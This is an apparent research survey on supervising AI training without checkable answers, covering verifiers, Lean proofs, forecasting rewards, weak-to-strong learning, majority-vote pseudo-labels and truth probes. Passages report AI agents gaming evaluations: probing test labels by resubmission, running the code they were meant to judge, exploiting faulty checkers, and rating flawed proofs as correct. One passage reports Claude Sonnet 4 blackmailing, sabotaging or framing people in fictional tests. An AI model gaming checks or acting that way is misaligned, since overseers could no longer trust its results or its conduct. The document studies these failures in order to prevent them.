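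Wen and colleagues then had the same people judge a model that was better than they were. On 64 harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 28 right, while the model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged about 40 (63%). People who saw two of the model's answers got 44 right. When they also saw two of its critiques they got 45, and with a further level of critiques they got 42. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the answers, and the differences between the later levels could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't train a model on any of these judgements, so the experiment covers only the evaluation half of recursive reward modelling.

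### What has been tried since 2025

Very little work with current models tests iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues described it. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people split open-ended questions, trained a model on the combined answers and repeated this over several rounds. Researchers have tried parts of this process separately, mostly on questions with known answers.

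Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained by a method the company calls "iterated distillation and amplification". *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to 671 billion parameters. Here amplification means giving the model more computation, for example to reason for longer, check its answers or try several times. The model then trains on the results. No person decides how to split a question, so nothing outside the model corrects a mistaken idea of what a good answer is. The company says the method isn't limited to subjects with checkable answers, but the evidence in its first announcement comes from standard benchmarks, which have answer keys.

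*D-CORE* (2026) comes closer to the original loop. A model splits a task that requires software tools, solves the parts and trains on the combined solution. However, the model is given a reference solution when it splits the task, and the researchers call these references the most critical factor in how well it does this. *AgentArk* (2026) covers the distillation step by training one model on the conclusions and reasoning of a group of models. A survey, *Deep Research* (2025), describes a similar project that recorded teams of agents at work and kept 16,433 runs after removing trivial and incorrect ones. For questions without known answers, developers would need another way to decide which runs to remove.

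Errors still spread in these newer systems. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), models split long inputs and call copies of themselves to process the pieces. One model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse on average when its copies could make calls of their own, because it often wrote faulty code and so did the copies.

The most recent attempt resembles recursive reward modelling without the person. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained a single model to split tasks, solve the parts and write the criteria for grading them. An outside judge helped train the model only in writing criteria, and the model learned to solve tasks from its own grades. It beat other recursive agents by an average of 5.4 points on one set of synthetic tasks and 13.1 on another. Surprisingly, its own grades worked better for training than the judge's. This is encouraging for saving human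 effort, but synthetic tasks don't test whether such grades remain sound when nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deciding which tasks are suited to splitting into smaller ones was an open problem. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still described it as open in October 2026, along with the problem of splitting a task without losing the purpose of the oversight.

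## Training on questions with checkable answers and relying on transfer

Even when a question is split well, people still have to judge the parts. Developers can avoid this by training a model on questions whose answers a program can check or events have already settled, then using it on the questions they care about. Occasionally a program can check those answers too, as with open theorems, where it can check any formal proof. Usually it can't, and developers rely on transfer, meaning that a skill learned on one kind of question carries over to another.

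### Finding an answer and checking one

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes. *ReSyn* uses this difference to train a model without an answer key. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that generate puzzles and check proposed solutions, and 418 kinds of puzzle remained after filtering. Claude could write a correct checker for some puzzles that it would have struggled to solve. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 puzzles raised its score on a set of reasoning tests by 14%, from 65.9 to 75.2. Training on answers written by a model, with no checking program, raised it by only 4%.

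For software, the checker is usually a set of tests, which cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one of these studies, an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found them for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from a widely used software benchmark.

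How much a checker's errors harm training depends on the kind of error. Suppose a checker randomly accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones. The learning signal is then multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, the model gets 70% of the signal, so it mostly learns more slowly. One model scored 72% on competition mathematics after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards.

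Checker errors do much more harm when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of the answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof checker leaves much less room for such tricks. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. A developer can reward a model for each accepted proof without a reference proof to compare it with.

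On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and a prose version is more than 250,000 pages long.

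The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

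In September, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved another famous open problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and that Lean had checked that result too.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 38 of those pieces of code don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought so.

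Checkers can also have bugs, and AI agents are very good at finding them, so a model could in principle learn to exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Lean's developers responded to such bugs in its kernel by adding several more checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner, who created one of the verified checkers, says he hasn't yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug without being asked to (2026, *Riemann con leche*).

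Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem because a kernel, a small program that verifies formal proofs, can check it. A health ministry would find it harder to act on a forecast that nobody could explain, and it would have no kernel to check the forecast.

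### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in words, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade such proofs and used its grades as rewards. They collected 17,503 competition problems that mostly ask for a proof, and trained in a loop:

1. A model writes proofs, and experts score a sample of them. A complete proof gets 1, a sound one with small gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.
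2. A verifier learns to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
3. Experts also grade the verifier's lists of faults, and a second verifier, the meta-verifier, learns to do the same. Its grade multiplies the first verifier's reward.
4. A generator learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly, each followed by the generator's own assessment of the proof.
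5. The generator's new proofs are harder to grade, so they become training material for a better verifier, and the loop starts again.

Without the third step, a verifier could earn the full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it made up the reasons. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96 when this step was added.

The generator has to be honest about its own work to earn the highest reward. For an answer in the right format, the reward is

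0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0. The generator's reward is 0 if it rates the proof as perfect, and 0.24 if it gives the proof 0 and describes the faults accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. Without this formula, a generator asked to judge its own proof tended to rate it as correct, even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

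Experts couldn't keep up with the harder proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labels as well. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault several times. A proof got the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks found that they matched expert judgement well.

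The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds of revision.

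Passing 64 examinations by the same model is weaker evidence than passing 64 independent ones, because the same model can miss the same error each time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. They also cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Retraining the verifier on each round's hardest proofs is meant to prevent this. It seems to have worked on competition problems, where experts could still tell whether the verifier was right.

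### Forecasts that have come due

A developer can check a forecast against the actual outcome, much as Lean can check a proof, but only once the outcome is known. The developer can therefore train a forecasting model on questions that have already resolved, provided the model can't see the answers.

Developers usually split the questions by date. They might train on questions that resolved by June 2026 and test on questions asked from July onwards. A random split would make the model seem better at forecasting than it is, because some training questions would give away answers to test questions. For example, if the model learns in training that a central bank raised interest rates in March, it can use that to answer a test question about whether mortgage rates rose that month.

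Later information can also leak in by routes other than the model's original training text. A search tool may return an old article that somebody has since updated. A question's wording can reveal the answer, because people who write questions from old news stories tend to ask about things that happened.

The reward also has to make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model believes an event is 70% likely:

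| Forecast | Expected squared difference | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the model does best by giving 70%. If the developer left out the squaring, the model would do best by giving 100%. The logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues used is also proper.

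Skill at forecasting a month ahead may not carry over to forecasting thirty years ahead. Most things stay the same over a month, so a model can score well by predicting little change. Slow trends and rare upheavals matter far more over thirty years, and short-range questions barely test how well a model understands them.

Suppose two models differ only in how likely they consider a certain kind of upheaval, with one putting the chance at 0.1% a month and the other at 0.3%. A thousand one-month questions would include on average one such event at the first rate and three at the second, so the models' scores will hardly show which is more accurate. Over thirty years, or 360 months, the chance of at least one upheaval is 30% at the first rate and 66% at the second. This calculation assumes that the rate stays the same for all thirty years, which is itself a long-range forecast. Until 2056, a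 developer can check little about a model's long-range forecasts beyond whether they are consistent with one another.

### Easy questions and weak teachers

Forecasting further ahead than the training questions do is an example of easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trains on easier questions with known answers and then tackles harder questions that have none. In a related method, weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels made by a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. Researchers hope that its labels, though often wrong, will lead the strong model to use what it already knows rather than copy the mistakes.

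Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a measure of success in 2023, performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on the same test. The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling.

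In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On that task, a strong model usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to raise PGR. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods compared the teacher's labels with the student's first guesses,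 estimated where the teacher was likely to be wrong, and trained the student on the corrected labels.

The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, and 0.97 is probably too high. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could learn the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether its score went up. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

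The mathematics and coding tasks were meant to test whether a method works on harder material. In coding, for example, the student trained on easy and medium problems and was tested on harder ones. But methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. A good result on harder questions therefore doesn't prove that the intended skill has carried over.

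Wen and colleagues tested methods in new settings without redesigning them. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough. A later Anthropic study, in which agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, was more successful. Its best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and on a separate audit of behaviour.

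A more basic limitation is that PGR can't be computed on questions without labels. It requires correct answers to the test questions, and computing the ceiling also requires correct training labels. Researchers can use PGR to find methods that work on questions with known answers, but they then have to trust that those methods will work on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Learning the prior

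In all these methods, the training process determines how a model extends what it has learned to new questions, and people find out afterwards, if at all. In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way for people to supervise this generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains the method with an example about photographs of dogs.

Suppose every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photographs are on grass. A model could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labels equally well, and ordinary training may produce the second.

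Christiano's method searches for a set of written instructions, Z, instead of a rule hidden in a network. It looks for the Z with the highest value of

log (plausibility of Z) + Σ log (probability of each known label, given Z)

People supply both quantities, and models learn to imitate their judgements so that the search can try many versions of Z. Suppose each rule gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 known labels, so the natural logarithms of those probabilities add up to −10.5. If people give the wolf-like rule a prior probability of 1 in 10 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 10,000, adding the logarithms of the priors gives totals of −12.8 and −19.7, so the wolf-like rule has the higher total. People then use it to label some of the photographs taken on grass, and a model trains on those labels. The model doesn't have to generalise from snow to grass because people have already done so.

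For forecasting, Z could be a few pages of assumptions about how the world works, such as how fast trends continue or how often governments reverse a policy. People would judge whether the assumptions are plausible, test them against past forecasts, and apply the best set to questions about 2056. The record of short-term forecasts supports one of the two upheaval rates only slightly more than the other, so the choice between them depends mostly on what people find plausible, and they may be wrong. But the rate would be written down where critics could dispute it, rather than hidden in a network's parameters.

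*Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because there is no simple way to tell which small change would improve a text. Some knowledge, such as what a face looks like, may be impossible to put into words. Z could also be a network with labelled parts, but then people would need to check that a part labelled "husky" doesn't detect snow instead. If Z grew to the size of a library, people would need help to use it, perhaps from iterated amplification or debates between models.

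### Whether transfer can be measured

A simpler hope is that models won't need special training for questions without checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will improve models at other tasks too, including those nobody can check. *ReSyn* gives this some support. A model trained on its logic and algorithm puzzles also improved from 82.3% to 91.4% on school mathematics problems and from 9.8% to 14.0% on a much harder competition. Both tests have answer keys, though, so the gains only show transfer between checkable tasks.

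Bowkis and colleagues don't count models' good writing as evidence of such transfer, since people can label ordinary writing reliably. In their framing, the true task is the one people want done, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest. The training proxy is a related task that is easier to train on, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that gets good at the proxy may have learned a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, it may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests. Measuring the transfer directly requires a way to score the true task, and anyone who had that could train on the true task instead of the proxy.

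The argument is that we can't tell whether transfer works, not that it fails. Bowkis and colleagues say researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a proxy will work or find better ways to judge the true task. In the meantime, they suggest testing proxies on stand-ins with known answers. These could be drawn from research finished after a model's training data ends, so the model hasn't seen the results, or they could be questions that experts can answer but the people supervising the model can't.

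If training on checkable tasks kept improving performance on research problems whose results came in later, it would be reasonable to expect some improvement on problems whose results aren't in yet. But the problems that resolve within a year or two are likely to be those with the clearest experiments. Such tests would leave out questions that take thirty years to resolve, because there are no results yet to use as labels.

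### Training close to the test and far from it

How far training carries over also depends on the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, looking at behaviour rather than knowledge. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

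Training the model on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A very different set of examples did as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In these conversations, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer but takes no action. The quality of the answers was essential. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

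The advice data also gave the best overall result on an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test lowered the test score without a matching improvement on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it leaves most of the problem in place and makes it harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

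The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own audits. The researchers don't fully understand why some data transferred better, and they could compare the two kinds of training only because they had a second test that resembled neither. A developer who trains a forecaster on one-month questions could set up a similar test with five- and ten-year questions that have resolved since the model's training data ends, though there are almost none at present.

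## Using a model's own agreement and consistency as labels

A developer with no program to check answers and no past outcomes to compare them with can still get labels from the model itself. A model often gives different answers when asked the same question many times, and on many tasks the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Its answers to related questions can also support or contradict one another. Developers can use either kind of agreement to create pseudo-labels, which are labels the model produces and then learns from as if they were correct.

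### Training on the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on their own majority votes. One round goes like this:

1. The model attempts a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program picks 32 of the attempts and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
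4. An update makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the changed model votes again in the next round.

Suppose 26 of the 64 attempts answer 204, 15 answer 210, and the other 23 are scattered among many numbers. The pseudo-label is 204, although it has less than half the votes. If the true answer is 210, training rewards the 26 wrong attempts and discourages the 15 correct ones. The other 23 still get the right reward, which is zero, because they are wrong too.

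Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then scored it on the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 problems from MATH. It also improved on tests it had not trained on. But on graduate science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the five other models in the main comparison gained between 1 and 5 points. Those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Most of the models started not far above that, so their votes probably contained little information.

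The trained models did better than the original models' majority votes, which is surprising because those votes supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model votes again in every round, so the labels improve as the model does. Some of the gain may come from something other than voting. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, cite evidence that even random rewards raise Qwen models' scores on such tests, though not those of Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B gained less from voting, but its score on the MATH problems still rose from 48.6% to 63.7%.

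### What each round does to the model

He, Zuo and colleagues worked out the effect of this training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

expected reward − β × (distance from the current model)

The distance measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. This objective has a known solution. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. Under voting, the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others. If the model gives the most common answer with probability p, the new probability is therefore

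p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β = 1 and the model gives an answer 40% of the time, one round raises that share to 64%, since 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and 1.087/(1.087 + 0.6) = 0.64. The share reaches 83% after the second round and 97% after the fourth. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer that starts at 40% rises just as fast.

A larger β only slows this down. Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), about 2.718 when β is 1 and 1.105 when β is 10. With β at 10, the same answer needs 20 rounds to reach 83%. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening, and extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's confidence. Real training takes only one step towards the solution in each round, so the probability rises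 more slowly than these figures suggest.

The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. He et al. trained a small model on six problems, one at a time, where the attempt with the highest reward was usually wrong. After this training, the model correctly answered two other problems it had been getting wrong. This kind of effect may explain how voting can take a model beyond its original majority answers, even though sharpening on any one question only strengthens the answers the model already favoured.

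### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on answers chosen by vote matched or beat training on the true answers on three tests. Then the model's attempts continued to agree more while accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five kinds of reward, and nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, training lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems, before it collapsed.

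The other four rewards use no vote. They reward confidence, measured by the probabilities the model gives to its own words, and some are easy to game. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer scores 0.12 and a 40-token answer scores 0.015, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Two others reward low average uncertainty about the next token. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model learned to repeat itself. The fourth rewards the model for giving possible next tokens probabilities that are far from equal. This reward and voting both lasted longer than the other three.

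To see whether such training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using one of the uncertainty rewards. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

Collapse also depends on the number of problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did not. The model improved on other tests after training on 32 problems, even though its initial majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. He et al. suspect that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. This makes voting fairly safe for adapting a model to a short list of questions. But a higher test score is poor evidence that the labels were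 right if wrong labels can also raise scores.

He and colleagues suggest using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training on true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more, and the prediction took less than a fifth of the computation. They say the method needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires the true answers.

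A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse at many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, and got worse at 21.6%. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse at more than half of the 500 MATH problems, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more reliable on others.

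Votes were close on many of the lost problems. On the problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the rate at which the winning answer changes between training steps can serve as a warning sign without any labels. This rate rises while no answer dominates and drops once one does, before accuracy visibly falls.

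Their remedy reduces the reward while the winning answer keeps changing, gives a little reward to strong runners-up, and skips some updates once a contested vote has settled. It raised average scores by 2 to 5 points over ordinary voting. The method can slow the damage, but it can't detect whether a vote has settled on the right answer or a wrong one.

### Which errors more votes can fix

A majority vote can produce a wrong label because the model's most likely answer is wrong. It can also do so by chance, when the most likely answer is right but happens to lose among the attempts sampled. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability ρ, the chance that the vote differs from the model's most likely answer is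 at most

e^(−2m(ρ − 0.5)²)

where m is the number of attempts, which must be odd to avoid ties. For a model that is right 70% of the time and makes 101 attempts, this is e^(−8.08), or about 0.03%. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the same bound means that the vote is wrong at least 99.97% of the time. The bound is loose when the contest is close, so the two middle rows of this table use the binomial distribution instead:

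| Chance that one attempt is right | Wrong label with 101 attempts | Wrong label with 1,001 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | at most 0.03% | almost never |
| 52% | about 34% | about 10% |
| 48% | about 66% | about 90% |
| 30% | at least 99.97% | almost always |

When a question has two possible answers, taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the labels more accurate if the model is right even slightly more than half the time, and less accurate if it is right even slightly less than half the time. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across the others. Voting therefore suits mathematics problems with numerical answers better than yes-or-no questions about policy.

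Wang and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to detect a wrong majority without outside information, because a decisive wrong vote looks as trustworthy as a decisive right one. Their method addresses only chance variation in the vote, by training more cautiously on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best earlier voting method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Other repairs change how the votes are counted. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting reduces dozens of attempts to one answer and discards the information in the losing answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority as correct only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers it judges to be wrong. Both methods still rely only on the model's own attempts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*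 (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check by giving extra votes to attempts whose calculations a program confirms, but this only works where a program can do the checking.

Voting is also a poor fit for forecasts. Suppose that in 60% of its attempts a model predicts that a vaccine policy will succeed, and in the rest it predicts failure. That split may be a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty, but sharpening would train the model to predict success every time. Voting on essays or policy proposals requires a rule for deciding which attempts count as the same answer, and He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable rule.

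### Searching inside the model for truth

Another approach examines a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) instead of its output. A model may represent a statement as false but still output it, for instance because many people on the internet repeat it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding which statements a model represents as true without using labels.

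Take the question of whether cats are mammals. The researchers give the model the question with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No", and record its activations at the end of each version. The two records differ because the last word differs, and also because one version is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" records from each "Yes" record, and do the same for "No". They then fit a probe, which is a simple formula that turns a record into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives the "Yes" version p⁺ and the "No" version p⁻, the loss is

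loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first part is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second part penalises it when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

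Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and kept the better one. They also suggest identifying the true group without labels by using statements that combine two others with "and".

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. This is some evidence that the activations contained knowledge that the model's output didn't show. However, all ten sets had equal numbers of each answer, and the possible answers to a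 real question are rarely equally likely.

Many other features also reverse when "Yes" becomes "No", such as whether a famous economist would agree with the statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes truth is the most prominent difference left after removing the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed that this assumption can fail, and that the probe can instead detect whether a statement matches the opinion of a character in the prompt.

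### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and their co-authors try to avoid this problem by asking more of the labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

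In the paper's example, the model labels four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true fit one idea of harmlessness, so the model can predict each label from the other three. If it gives each a probability of 0.9, and α is 50, the score is about −21.

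Labelling all four claims true is even easier to predict. With probabilities of 0.95, P(D) contributes about −10, and the two contradictory pairs, counted once in each direction, subtract only another 4. The nonsensical labels therefore win with −14. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone does leave many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

1. It gives random labels to about eight examples.
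2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the conflicting examples and keeps the pair with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. It sometimes accepts a lower score too, especially early on, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels.
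5. It repeats this until it has labelled the whole set, usually after two to four steps per example. The researchers then train the model on the labels.

They tested ICM on Llama models that had learned to predict text but had no further training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Trained on existing labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
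| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

The existing labels were correct answers except in the third task, where each came from a single human annotator. The blog task is the most relevant to questions that people can't judge, because human annotators got only about 60% right. The model already had a skill that the annotators lacked, and training it on their labels would have made it worse.

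Wen and colleagues wrote that the results seemed "too good to be true", so they repeated the experiment with unlabelled files, and a co-author reproduced the findings with separate code. ICM lost only a moderate amount of accuracy when all eight initial labels were wrong. Removing the contradiction rule made little difference for misconceptions, but it nearly always led the model to give every pair of replies the same label.

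The researchers then used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies for Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a chat assistant. The assistant scored about as well overall as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. This experiment is stronger evidence than a benchmark result because it used a large commercial model and realistic data. However, another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, and the reward model built with ICM was less accurate than the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

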